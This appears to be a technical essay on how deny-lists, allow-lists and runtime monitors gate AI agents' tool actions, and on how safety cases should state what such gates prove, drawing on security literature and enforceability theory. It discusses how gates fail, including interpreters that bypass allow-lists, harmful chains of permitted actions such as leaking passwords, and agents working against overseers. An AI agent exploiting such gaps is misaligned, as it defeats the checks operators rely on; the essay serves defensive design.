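# What deny-lists and allow-lists can certify about AI agents, and how a safety case should state the risk they leave

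## Deny-lists, allow-lists and the claims made for them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files or making network requests. Some of those actions can do damage, so the people who deploy agents often put a gate in front of the tools, which checks a proposed action and permits it, blocks it or refers it to someone. The simplest gates work from lists. A deny-list gate blocks the actions on its list and permits all others, while an allow-list gate permits only the actions on its list. Older writing on computer security calls the two kinds of list blacklists and whitelists.

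Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a software project, and the agent proposes the command `git push --force origin main`. Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files, and this command overwrites the shared copy of that history with the agent's own copy. Any work that colleagues have added in the meantime disappears from the shared copy. A deny-list permits the command if its author thought to block wiping the disk and taking administrator rights but didn't think of this. An allow-list that permits only reading files, running tests and recording changes locally blocks the command, but it also blocks an ordinary, harmless push. Some gates have a third category, "ask", which holds a command until a person approves or refuses it. An "ask" rule for anything that begins with `git push` sends both kinds of push to the programmer, who has to know what `--force` does to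 tell them apart.

Deny-lists and allow-lists differ in their default, which is what a gate does with an action that no rule mentions. A deny-list permits the action, and an allow-list blocks it. A gate with an "ask" category still needs a default, which its author can set to permit, block or ask.

Whoever deploys the agent may have to defend the decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case can cite a gate as a reason to believe that some harm will not happen. The wording of that reason matters because people may write either "the gate blocks forced pushes" or "the agent cannot damage the project" about the same gate, and the second claim is much stronger.

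Some safety cases also have to allow for a model that works against its overseers. Safety measures meant to hold even then are called AI control, and a gate can be one of them. But the choice between a deny-list and an allow-list matters just as much for an agent that is merely careless, and people in computer security had debated it for decades before AI agents existed.

### Default deny, from time-sharing to firewalls

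*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

They gave two arguments for it. The first is that the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of the objects they are protecting, and denying access by default is safer for those objects. The second is that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes access tends to allow something it shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, a programmer will discover within the hour that an allow-list omits the test command, but a deny-list's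 omission of the forced push may not be discovered until a forced push destroys something.

The second argument applies to entries missing from an allow-list, but not to entries that are too broad. An allow-list that permits any command beginning with `git push` also permits a forced push, and, as with a gap in a deny-list, no refusal reveals the mistake. The argument also relies on someone noticing refusals. In 1975 the party locked out was often a person, who would complain. An agent may try something else instead, so operators who want the early warning have to log refusals and read the log.

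Firewalls made the principle common practice. A firewall controls the traffic between networks, and the most basic kind, the packet filter, compares each packet of data with a table of rules. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Wack, Cutler and Pole, 2002) gives a sample table for an imaginary network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guidelines and replaced them in 2009, but the table still shows well how a packet filter works. The filter starts at the top and applies the first rule that matches. The ports in the first row are numbers that direct traffic to a particular program on a machine.

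| Rule | From | To | Action | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere | Internal network, ports above 1023 | Allow | Let replies back in |
| 2 | The firewall itself | Anywhere | Deny | Stop packets that pose as the firewall's own |
| 3 | Anywhere | The firewall itself | Deny | Keep outsiders off the firewall |
| 4 | Internal network | Anywhere | Allow | Let insiders reach outside servers |
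| 5 | Anywhere | Mail server, email only | Allow | Receive email |
| 6 | Anywhere | Web server, web traffic only | Allow | Serve web pages |
| 7 | Anywhere | Anywhere | Deny | Catch everything else |

Rule 7 is the default. Wack and colleagues warned that if an administrator accidentally skipped it, the firewall would permit all traffic from outside. The other six rules would be unchanged, so a reviewer who checks only the individual entries can fail to notice that the most important one is missing. Rules 2 and 3 are denials, so the table mixes allow and deny entries, as real rule sets often do.

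Scarfone and Hoffman (2009), in *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, advise organisations to block all inbound and outbound traffic that their policy does not expressly permit, and call this "deny by default". They argue that hosts, networks and protocols keep changing, so a list of what to forbid is always out of date. They also recommend updating the policy frequently, as new attacks appear or the organisation's needs change.

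Scarfone and Hoffman note that organisations generally set less strict rules for outgoing traffic, because most let their users reach a wide range of applications on millions of outside machines. Rule 4 in the sample table is one such rule. An agent usually runs inside the network and sends requests out, so a reviewer who is told that a company "follows standard firewall practice" learns little about whether the firewall denies the agent's own requests by default. A current requirement for US military networks, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The firewall must deny network communications traffic by default* (2025), does apply default deny to both incoming and outgoing traffic, and it rates a failure to comply as high severity.

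### Ranum's attack on default permit, and the replies

*The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), an essay by the firewall designer Marcus Ranum, argues bluntly for default deny and puts "default permit" first among the six. In the early days, he recalled, network managers secured an internet connection by switching off three incoming services they knew were risky and letting the rest through. After that, each new weakness found in a service they had not listed started a race between administrators and attackers.

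The second dumb idea on Ranum's list was "enumerating badness", which means listing every known bad thing to detect or block it. A typical anti-virus package knew of more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine, and he thought it was easier to keep track of the 30. He also used an allow-list to protect an online bank. A device in front of the bank's website passed on only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and diverted everything else to a locked-down server. He reported that the site had held up well, but this is only one site, and he was its adviser.

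McGraw, a software security specialist writing in November 2005, took the counting argument further and called the list of all possible dangerous things infinite. Internet addresses show a similar imbalance. Under IPv6, the newer addressing scheme, a single organisation's range can contain trillions of invalid addresses and only a few valid ones. Scarfone and Hoffman concluded that firewall rules that list invalid addresses will be less effective under IPv6 than under the older scheme.

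For software, the list of legitimate programs can be longer than the list of malicious ones. *The dark side of whitelisting* (Bontchev, 2007) describes Bit9, a company that was trying to list every legitimate program in existence. It had listed 2.7 billion files and was aiming for 10 billion, while anti-virus firms faced about 5,000 new malicious programs a month. Bontchev worked for one of those firms and had a product to defend. His figures do not really contradict Ranum's, because Ranum counted what one man needed on one machine and Bit9 was counting what all of its customters might ever need. How long an allow-list must be depends on how narrow the job is. An agent that only looks up the status of orders can have a very short one, while a coding agent that makes up its commands as it goes faces a problem closer to Bit9's.

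Ranum anticipated the objection that a company's network is too complicated for anyone to list what it relies on, and replied scornfully that a chief technology officer who has no idea what the technology is doing should not hold the title. Cruz (2005), in *Hacking*, a post to a security mailing list, strongly agreed, and argued that organisations seldom carry out default deny because the owners of most moderately complex systems don't know in detail what resources their software needs or what valid traffic looks like. Miessler objected that administrators look after systems other people wrote, and barely have the power to get patches installed, let alone redesign security from the ground up. McGraw, who sided with Ranum, also said that default deny works only if its author has a solid grasp of what people need to do. Ranum and Miessler disagree about whether ordinary organisations can meet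 that condition, and the answer surely varies from one organisation to the next.

Allow-lists also take work to maintain, because someone competent has to decide whether to add each new program. Bontchev thought local allow-lists practical only in tightly controlled companies with a skilled administrator, few programs and a ban on installing anything new. Schneier made a similar distinction in *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* (2011). He wrote that allow-lists suit places that admit few people, such as an office with a locked door, while deny-lists suit places that admit almost everyone, such as a casino with its book of banned gamblers. Among computers, he thought allow-lists best suited to machines like the ones in hotel lobbies that offer a browser and a few business programs.

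Passport control, an example Schneier credits to Ranum, uses a deny-list, an allow-list and some extra questioning for a middle group. An agent's "ask" category corresponds to that middle group. It saves upkeep because nobody has to classify every action in advance, but somebody still has to classify the action when it comes up. Bontchev doubted that users could do this, since a product that asks them whether a program is legitimate wants a decision they are generally not equipped to make. Cruz worried that yes-or-no security decisions shift responsibility for what follows onto the person who said yes. A safety case that relies on "ask" therefore needs evidence about the people who answer, including what the gate shows them and how often they refuse.

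Allow-lists are an incomplete defence, and deny-lists still have uses. Bontchev strongly supported the family of methods that includes allow-lists, but he held that neither an allow-list nor scanning can stop malware alone, and he wanted several layers of defence. Cruz described a situation in which a deny rule is the right tool. Developers know of a flaw but are two weeks away from a patch for thousands of machines, and the attack has a signature that no normal traffic resembles. A rule against that signature can be ready in hours or days, and it protects the machines until the patch arrives. Cruz conceded that attackers might find other ways to exploit the same flaw.

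### Three claims about one gate

Cruz's stopgap rule is easy to defend because the claim behind it is modest. Much of the disagreement over deny-lists and allow-lists comes from confusing three claims of very different strength: "these actions are blocked", "only these actions can run" and "what runs is harmless".

"These actions are blocked" is a claim about particular entries, and a tester can check it by submitting the forbidden actions and seeing whether the gate blocks them. Reading the list is not enough, because an earlier rule can override a later one. In the NIST sample table, rule 3 is meant to keep outsiders off the firewall. But the firewall's address is inside the internal network, and rule 1 admits traffic from anywhere to any internal address on a port above 1023. A packet sent to the firewall on such a port matches rule 1 first, so the table as printed lets it through despite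 rule 3. Even when the entries work, the claim doesn't cover actions missing from the list.

The claim "only these actions can run" holds only if the gate refuses unlisted actions by default and every action passes through it in a form it recognises. Bontchev described the difficulty by asking what a program is. A product that checks executable files against a list may ignore the small programs inside office documents. The CodeRed malware spread from one machine's memory to another's and was never saved as a file, so there was no file to check against an approved list. Similarly, if the gate checks an agent's commands but not its web requests, a safety case can claim "only these commands can run", but it needs a separate argument for the web requests.

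Neither of those claims covers consequences. "What runs is harmless" depends on a judgement about each entry on the allow-list. The gate does not make that judgement. Somebody made it earlier, with some harm in mind and some idea of how the agent would use the command. Wack and colleagues observed that when a packet filter allows an application, it allows every function within that application. Likewise, an entry for `git push` allows forced pushes as well as ordinary ones. Narrowing the entry to ordinary pushes removes that danger but leaves others. An ordinary push can still publish a file full of passwords, and the wording of the command does not show what the file contains.

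A gate that permits nothing would satisfy all three claims but be useless. Every real gate gives something up, and its designers can easily lose track of what. Saltzer and Schroeder defined "certify" as checking the accuracy, correctness and completeness of a protection mechanism. They warned that people who look only at mechanisms, especially ones that no attack could break even in principle, may trust the whole system too much. A firewall table or an agent's allow-list can pass such a check and still permit harm that nobody foresaw when writing the entries. Anyone writing "the gate prevents harm" in a safety case therefore has to establish first which of the three claims is true of that gate, given its rules and default.

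## Stating what each kind of list proves

"These actions are blocked" and "what runs is harmless" are very different claims about a list, though they can be confused. Set notation makes the difference clear. Let *A* be the set of all actions the agent could propose, and *H* the harmful actions in *A*. Let *D* be the actions on a deny-list and *P* the actions on an allow-list. We assume for now that the gate applies its list without error and checks each action separately.

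A deny-list gate permits everything in *A* that is not in *D*. Its uncovered harm is *H* ∖ *D*, the harmful actions it permits because they are not on the list. Nobody can tell the size of this set from the list, because the list omits its members. The list establishes only that uncovered harm is no larger than *A* ∖ *D*, the set of all unlisted actions, and this limit is useful only if someone knows what *A* contains.

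An allow-list gate permits only the actions in *P*, so its uncovered harm is *H* ∩ *P*, the harmful actions that somebody approved by mistake. That set cannot be larger than *P*. If the list has 25 entries, the gate permits at most 25 harmful actions, whatever the agent tries, and a reviewer knows to look for them among those entries.

Neither list proves that nothing harmful runs. To show that for a deny-list, someone would have to check that every member of *H* is in *D*, which means ruling out harm from everything off the list. For an allow-list, someone would have to check that *H* ∩ *P* is empty, which is much easier because *P* has only 25 entries.

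When a gate mixes permit and deny rules, as the sample firewall table does, where a review can start depends on the gate's default. If the default is to deny, the review can start with the permit rules, because every permitted action falls under at least one of them and deny rules can only reduce what they permit.

An exception inside a permit rule has the same problem as a deny-list, on a smaller scale. A rule that permits `git push` unless the command contains `--force` is an allow-list entry containing a one-item deny-list, and whoever writes it has to know every other way to write a push that overwrites history. Iyer, Masoumzadeh and Narendran (2022) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Negated Conditions and Negative Authorizations* that such "negated conditions" can express any policy that deny rules can, and some that deny rules can't. A policy with no deny rules may therefore still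 depend on somebody having listed all the exceptions.

At the extreme, the permit rule covers everything, and only the exceptions restrict anything. Sudo is a tool that lets chosen users run commands with another account's powers. Its Debian manual page (2025) describes rules that permit all commands except a few as generally ineffective and "advisory at best".

### An invented example

In this made-up example, an agent can run 1,000 commands, 40 of them harmful. A deny-list blocks 30 of the 40. An allow-list permits only the 25 commands that the job needs, but one of them is harmful and passed vetting by mistake. Then a software update adds 50 commands, two of them harmful, and nobody changes either list.

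| | Deny-list, before update | Deny-list, after | Allow-list, before update | Allow-list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands permitted | 970 | 1,020 | 25 | 25 |
| Harmful commands permitted | 10 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless commands blocked | 0 | 0 | 936 | 984 |

The update reduced the share of harmful commands the deny-list stopped from 75% to 71%, though nobody had edited the list. A tester who submitted its 30 entries would still see all 30 blocked both times. The allow-list let through one harmful command both before and after the update. The last row of the table shows the allow-list's drawback. If the job turns out to need a dozen of the commands it blocks, somebody has to vet a dozen more entries and may get another one wrong.

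In practice, neither author would have this table. An author who knew which 40 commands were harmful would have denied all 40. If the deny-list's author has vetted only the 30 entries, they can show only that at most 970 harmful commands get through, or at most 1,020 after the update. The allow-list's author can show that at most 25 get through, both before and after the update. To match that, the deny-list's author would have to vet nearly all of the other 970 commands, and then the 50 new ones.

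The allow-list's figure depends on the update not changing the 25 approved commands. If one of them gains an option that deletes files, it stays on the list even though its vetting is out of date. A count of uncovered actions is also not an estimate of risk by itself, because it leaves out how often the agent takes each action. An agent might run the one bad command on the allow-list every day and never try any of the 12 that the deny-list misses.

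Programmers who restrict ordinary software face the same drift. Linux's seccomp feature limits which system calls, or requests to the core of the operating system, a program can make. The Linux manual's *seccomp(2)* page strongly recommends an allow-list wherever possible, partly because a deny-list needs an update whenever Linux gains a potentially dangerous system call or option. Seccomp's strict mode is an allow-list of just four calls. One of them still lets a program ignore the usual timer signal, so the manual gives a different method for enforcing a time limit.

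Incomplete deny-lists are common enough to have their own entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. MITRE's *CWE-184* (updated 2026) explains that developers often use deny-lists as a quick fix and often cover only the best-known bad inputs. It advises using them only to detect suspicious activity, alongside a mechanism that recognises good input. CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, links 372 recorded vulnerabilities to this weakness in its database entry *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs*. One, described in an August 2026 advisory, affects a coding agent whose incomplete deny-list was its only barrier to destructive commands when it ran unattended. The 372 cases show that incomplete deny-lists lead to vulnerabilities in practice, but they don't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many deny-lists are in use.

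### Where the difference disappears

If *A* is finite and fully known, every allow-list has an equivalent deny-list, which forbids everything in *A* that is not in *P*. *H* ∖ *D* and *H* ∩ *P* are then the same set, so the two lists prove the same thing. In the invented example, a deny-list of 975 commands would have permitted the same 25 commands as the allow-list. This objection is correct, and the asymmetry comes from ignorance of *A* or change in *A*. On the day of the update, the 975-entry deny-list would have started to permit 50 commands that nobody had looked at.

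Some agents do have a small, known *A*. A customer-service agent might have three tools, each of which takes an order number and one of a few fixed options. A safety case for that agent can rest on either list, as long as it records the assumption that the tools are fixed and someone reviews the list before adding another tool. An agent with a shell, which runs commands written as text, doesn't have a small, known *A*. Commands can be any length and contain whole programs, so there is no complete list to take the complement of.

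A deny rule can also hold without anyone listing actions one by one. If the operator removes an agent's email tool, the agent cannot send any message through it, including messages nobody imagined, because the rule does not depend on a message's wording. The operator can then claim that the agent cannot use the email tool. Removing the tool does not establish that the agent cannot send email, because it may still be able to do so through a shell or a web browser. A broad deny rule holds only if the gate reliably recognises the whole class of actions, which is easier for a tool than for an effect such as "sending data out".

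The most damaging objection to the allow-list is that one permitted entry can let the agent take nearly every other action. A program interpreter, such as the command `python`, runs any program the agent gives it, and that program can delete files or open network connections as far as the account's permissions allow. If an allow-list of 25 entries includes an interpreter, "at most 25 harmful actions" is no longer a useful limit. If the wrongly vetted command in the invented example were an interpreter, the agent might be able to use it to reproduce the effects of all 40 harmful commands.

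Harm depends on what an entry can do, so the set derivation holds despite this objection only if *P* contains every effect the entries can have with any input the agent might supply. The reviewer has to work out those effects for each entry. Interpreters are not always obvious. Debian's manual notes that many editors, mail programs and text viewers can start other programs, and that restricting users to programs that cannot is often unworkable. A command that runs a project's tests raises the same difficulty, because it executes whatever code the tests contain, and a coding agent may have written some of it.

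### Sequences of permitted actions

So far we have considered actions that are harmful by themselves, but permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Suppose an agent may read a file of passwords to log in to a test server, and may send messages to report its progress to a team. A reviewer could reasonably approve both. If the agent reads the file and then puts its contents in a message, the passwords leak, even though *H* ∩ *P* was empty when the reviewer checked each action separately.

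A gate that judges each action on its own permits every sequence the agent can build from permitted actions, so even a short allow-list can permit too many sequences to review. An allow-list with *n* entries permits *n*<sup>*k*</sup> sequences of *k* steps, counting those that repeat an action. Twenty entries give 400 pairs, which a reviewer could read, but 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, sequences of five steps. Reading those at one per second would take 37 days without a break, and agents routinely take far more than five steps.

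*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues that harmful sequences are rarely visible in any single tool call. Its examples include a money transfer that is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion that is dangerous because nobody approved it. The paper also says that most of the defences that ship with agents are rules that look at one call or one prompt at a time.

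Limited experimental evidence suggests that considering combinations of tools helps. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that records facts about each tool, such as what it can reach and what effects it has, then decides which calls to permit. Three versions of its policy each classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. When the researchers removed the reasoning about combinations of tools, failures appeared even though the system still had the same facts about each tool. Twenty scenarios are very few, and the paper leaves longer chains of actions to future work.

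If reviewers can sort the 20 permitted actions into types, they don't have to read all 3.2 million sequences of length five. Suppose that three of the actions read secrets and two send something outside. Then 371,010 of the sequences contain a sending action after a secret-reading one. A single rule, "no sending after reading a secret", excludes all of them, and the reviewer only has to label 20 actions correctly. But the gate now has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

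### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider (not the Schneier of the passport example) worked out what gates with a memory can and can't do. He considered every mechanism that watches a system's steps and halts the system when the next step would break a policy. This class includes firewalls and list-based gates that stop the agent at a violation. Such a monitor can base its decision on the steps so far and the next one, but not on what the system will do later or might have done instead.

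This limits the policies it can enforce. First of all, each run must obey or break the policy by itself, without comparison with other possible runs. Write *p*(σ) for "run σ obeys the policy", τσ for the finite run τ followed by σ, and σ[..*i*] for the first *i* steps of σ. Schneider then needs two more conditions:

- If *p*(τ) is false, *p*(τσ) is false for every σ. A run that has gone wrong can't become acceptable later, because the monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
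- If *p*(σ) is false, *p*(σ[..*i*]) is false for some *i*. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps, so the monitor gets a chance to act.

Policies that meet all these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. "Safety" is a technical term here and covers trivial rules as well as vital ones. Schneider's theorem is that no mechanism of this kind can exactly enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

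| Policy | Safety property? | Can a monitor that halts the system enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody performs a forbidden operation | Yes | Yes |
| No message goes out after a file read | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody waits more than a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds | Yes | No |
| Nobody waits forever | No | No |
| Every customer who pays gets the service | No | No |
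| No information flows from one place to another | No | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |

Waiting forever fails the test because, however long someone has waited, access might still come at the next step. The payment policy fails for a similar reason, since a monitor can block everything a seller does after the customer has paid except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver. A gate on an agent can therefore support the claim "the agent never deletes a backup" but not "the agent always makes a backup in the end".

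The information-flow row matters most for leaks. Whether a message gives away a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, but a monitor observes only the run that happens. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after a file read. That rule prevents leaks through messages, but it also stops an agent that has read a public instruction file from reporting that it has finished.

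Schneider used this ban to illustrate what he called a security automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the system's steps. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where it accepts any step. A file read moves it to the state "file read", where it accepts anything except a send. A plain deny-list or allow-list is an automaton with a single state, since nothing the agent has done changes what it may do next.

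An automaton also depends on how well its author has defined the steps. Schneider warned that there may be many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that the definition of "send" has to include all of them. The automaton therefore has the same weakness as a deny-list, because after a file read it permits every step it doesn't recognise as a send. A stricter author could list the few local actions permitted after a file read and block the rest.

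Researchers have begun to build gates with this sort of memory for AI agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which records tool calls and their results and checks whether the next call would still fit the policy. For example, it can refuse a call if the agent has not used the authentication tool first. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule that forbids uploading a file if the agent copied it from a protected one and has not rewritten it since. The rule works on separate tools for writing and copying files, but *Tether* only approximates it for a general-purpose shell, where each step is a line of text. History rules also depend on an accurate record, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* points out that an attacker may be able to write into that record.

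### Monitors that edit actions, and actions nobody can take back

Schneider's theorem shows that a monitor cannot enforce a policy that is not a safety property, but it doesn't guarantee that a monitor can enforce every policy that is one. The limit on waiting in seconds is a safety property that no monitor can enforce, because no monitor can stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login within three time units of a failure" because it can observe the failure and the clock, and block the login. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the violation happens when the clock ticks. The paper's conditions for enforceability are necessary and sufficient, so they identify exactly the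 policies that a halting monitor can enforce.

*Edit Automata*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), describes more powerful monitors, which can suppress an action without halting the program, insert actions of their own, or do both. They wrote that a good monitor should be sound, meaning that whatever reaches the outside world obeys the policy. It should also be transparent, which means it should preserve the meaning of runs that already obey the policy and so cannot block everything.

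A monitor that can edit a program's actions can enforce more than safety properties, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). The monitor holds back the actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect. Once the actions so far add up to an acceptable run, the monitor releases them all together. Database transactions work in much the same way, since either every step takes effect or none does. This method enforces what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when it keeps returning to points at which everything so far is acceptable. Renewal properties include every safety property and some others, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

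*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) characterises the policies that a different mechanism can enforce, a tool that rewrites a program before it runs. It also corrects problems in the earlier account of monitors. Schneider's original conditions did not require the monitor's check to always reach an answer, which is impossible for some policies.

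Holding actions back works only if they can wait. Ligatti and colleagues pointed out that a monitor can't hold back an email until it has checked what the program does with the reply, because there can be no reply until the email is sent. Many of an agent's actions are like this, including payments and calls to other companies' services. But a gate can hold a whole batch of edits to a private copy of a project until someone has checked them.

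Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies these results to AI agents whose gates must decide before an irreversible action happens. Such a gate can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace one action with another. Ray's example is the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An editing monitor could enforce this by holding the payment until the confirmation arrived. A gate that lets the payment through can't recall it if no confirmation comes, and a gate that blocks the payment interferes with an agent that was about to confirm it. Ray proves no separate theorem for gates that refer an action to a person, so a safety case that relies on an "ask" category can't simply cite this theorem.

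Ray's result also assumes that the gate gets a correct answer for every condition in its policy. He imagines an assistant with three rules. Two of them, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access, depend on facts that a program can look up. The third forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. A program can check the recipient against the list, but only a fallible judge can decide whether the text contains personal data, because that depends on what the text means. If the judge misses a home address, the gate will permit the email even though it has applied its rule as written.

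## Judging whether a check can catch every harmful action

Suppose a coding agent asks to run a 200-line script it has just written. No list has an entry for the script, and an entry for the interpreter that runs it would cover every other script too. To judge this script, the gate has to work out what the script would do before letting it run. Computer scientists call this static analysis. Møller and Schwartzbach's *Static Program Analysis* defines it as reasoning about the behaviour of programs without running them. Compilers have long used it to make programs faster, and security tools use it to look for bugs.

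A gate that judges an action in advance can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Gate permits the action | Gate blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is harmful** | Missed violation | Correct block |
| **Action is harmless** | Correct permission | False alarm |

A gate is sound if it never misses a violation, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. Both properties depend on which harm is specified, so a gate can be sound for deleted backups but useless against leaked passwords.

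In the invented example of 1,000 commands, the deny-list was complete because it blocked no harmless commands, but it was not sound because it missed ten harmful ones. The allow-list was neither complete nor sound, though removing its one bad entry would have made it sound.

A deny-list whose entries are all harmful is complete, but it is sound only if it includes every harmful action. An allow-list whose entries are all harmless is sound, but it is complete only if it includes every harmless action. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and a gate that permits everything is complete. A reader who learns only that a gate is sound therefore still needs to know how much useful work it blocks.

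### A conflict over the words

Specialists disagree about what "sound" and "complete" mean. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues use "soundness" as above, for the ability to detect all possible errors of a certain class. The coding standard of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University instead calls a tool complete if it finds every violation of a guideline, and sound if it raises no false alarms. In Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* (2018), two engineers who build such tools warn that some people call a tool sound when they mean that all its findings are real bugs.

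Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, traces both uses of "sound" to a single definition from logic, under which an analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true. Soundness therefore rules out false alarms when the claim is that a program has a bug, and missed bugs when the claim is that it has no bug of a given kind. According to an abstract for a talk at SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, people typically call a static analysis sound if it catches all bugs, but call a dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs, sound if it warns only of true bugs. A gate on an agent resembles both kinds of analysis, because it judges each action in advance but while the agent is running.

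Official definitions don't settle what "sound" means for a check. Chapman, in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, quotes the avionics standard DO-333, under which a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true", but a reader still has to find out which property the method asserts. A safety case should therefore write "no missed violations" or "no false alarms" in full and name the kind of violation. Otherwise, a reviewer who learned the terms from the SEI standard would read "the gate is sound" as a promise that it raises no false alarms.

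### Why no analyser is right about every program

A perfect analyser would miss nothing, raise no false alarms and always finish with an answer. No such analyser can exist for programs in general. To see why, imagine that somebody has written one called `DeletesBackups`, which reads any program and correctly answers whether running it will delete a company's backups. Take any other program, *Q*, and write a script with two steps:

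1. Run *Q* on a sealed-off machine that cannot reach the backups.
2. Delete the backups.

The script reaches step 2 and deletes the backups if *Q* eventually halts, but never gets there if *Q* runs forever. Anyone could therefore find out whether *Q* halts by giving the script to `DeletesBackups`.

But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine whether *Q* halts for every *Q*. If one could, somebody could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will halt and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. `DeletesBackups` would make it possible to determine this for every *Q*, so it can't exist.

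The same argument applies to more than backups. Georgia Tech's *Static Program Analysis*, a set of lecture notes, uses it on a question that looks much easier, whether a variable has the same value at the end of every run. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers all such questions. No program can decide a property of programs if the property meets two conditions, which lecture slides from Brown University set out. The property must be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. It must also depend only on what a program does, so two programs that behave identically must both have it or both lack it.

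A gate can always determine whether a script contains the text `rm`, the usual Unix command for deleting files. That property fails the second condition, because a script can delete files without containing those letters. List-based gates always reach an answer because they check the text of a command, but the result may give the operator little information about the damage.

Rice's theorem rules out an analyser that is right about every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, and an analyser can be right whenever it gives a definite answer, as long as it sometimes answers "cannot tell". The theorem matters for agents that can write and run their own programs, but not for the customer-service agent with three fixed tools.

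### Whether a permission can leak

The same difficulty can arise in the rules by which users give each other access, even without any general-purpose programs. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models these rules using a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights the user or process has over the object, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it.

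They asked whether, from a given starting table, any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that did not already have it. An operator might ask this about an agent that can create accounts and share files. Even if every command looks reasonable, some series of them might give an outsider write access to the customer database.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a right will leak. Their proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each square of the tape is a row in the table, and each square has the "own" right over the next one, which keeps them in order. The symbol on each square and the machine's current state are stored as rights that a square has over itself. The commands reproduce the machine's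 moves. The right that stands for "finished" appears in the table exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could always predict the leak could also solve the halting problem.

The problem is easier for restricted systems. If every command makes only a single change, an algorithm can always solve it, though Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. If no command can create anything, the table stays finite and an algorithm can again solve the problem, but it would probably need exponential time in the worst case. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976. The time needed to decide its security grows only in proportion to its size.

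Harrison and colleagues said their result should not discourage people from verifying operating systems, though they would have to work on restricted or individual cases. An agent's operator can often choose the restriction. If the agent has no commands that grant rights or create accounts, the operator does not have to check sequences of grants by the agent, but may still have to check other users' commands.

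### Where "cannot tell" goes

Cousot writes in *Abstract Interpretation* that an automatic tool can run forever, miss errors or raise false alarms on programs it cannot decide. A gate can't keep an agent waiting forever, so in practice it has a time limit, and an analysis that runs out of time also counts as "cannot tell".

The gate's default for inconclusive analyses determines what its operator can claim. If the gate blocks these cases, it misses no violations, provided that every "harmless" answer from the analyser is correct. If it permits them, it raises no false alarms, provided that every "harmful" answer is correct. If it refers them to a person, either claim also depends on that person's judgement. A reviewer should check what happens when the analyser times out, crashes or is given a script in a language it can't parse, because a gate that permits scripts in any of these cases is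 unsound even if its analyser is sound.

The analyser must also give definite answers often enough to be useful. A tool could escape the halting problem by always answering "don't know", but that would be silly, according to course notes from King's College London. Most of the work in static analysis goes into reducing the number of undecided cases without getting any definite answers wrong.

Interval analysis is a simple way to do this. Instead of following the exact value of each variable, the analyser keeps a lowest and a highest possible value. If *x* lies in [0, 10], then *x* + 1 lies in [1, 11], and the analyser knows that dividing by *x* + 1 is safe without trying any value of *x*. The rule for subtraction takes the extreme cases:

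[*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]

Suppose a program divides 100 by (*x* − *x* + 1). The divisor is always 1, so the division is safe. But the analyser applies its rule to *x* − *x* and gets [0 − 10, 10 − 0], or [−10, 10]. Adding 1 gives [−9, 11], which contains zero, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that can never happen. The false alarm arises because the rule treats the two appearances of *x* as separate numbers, so one could be 0 and the other 10.

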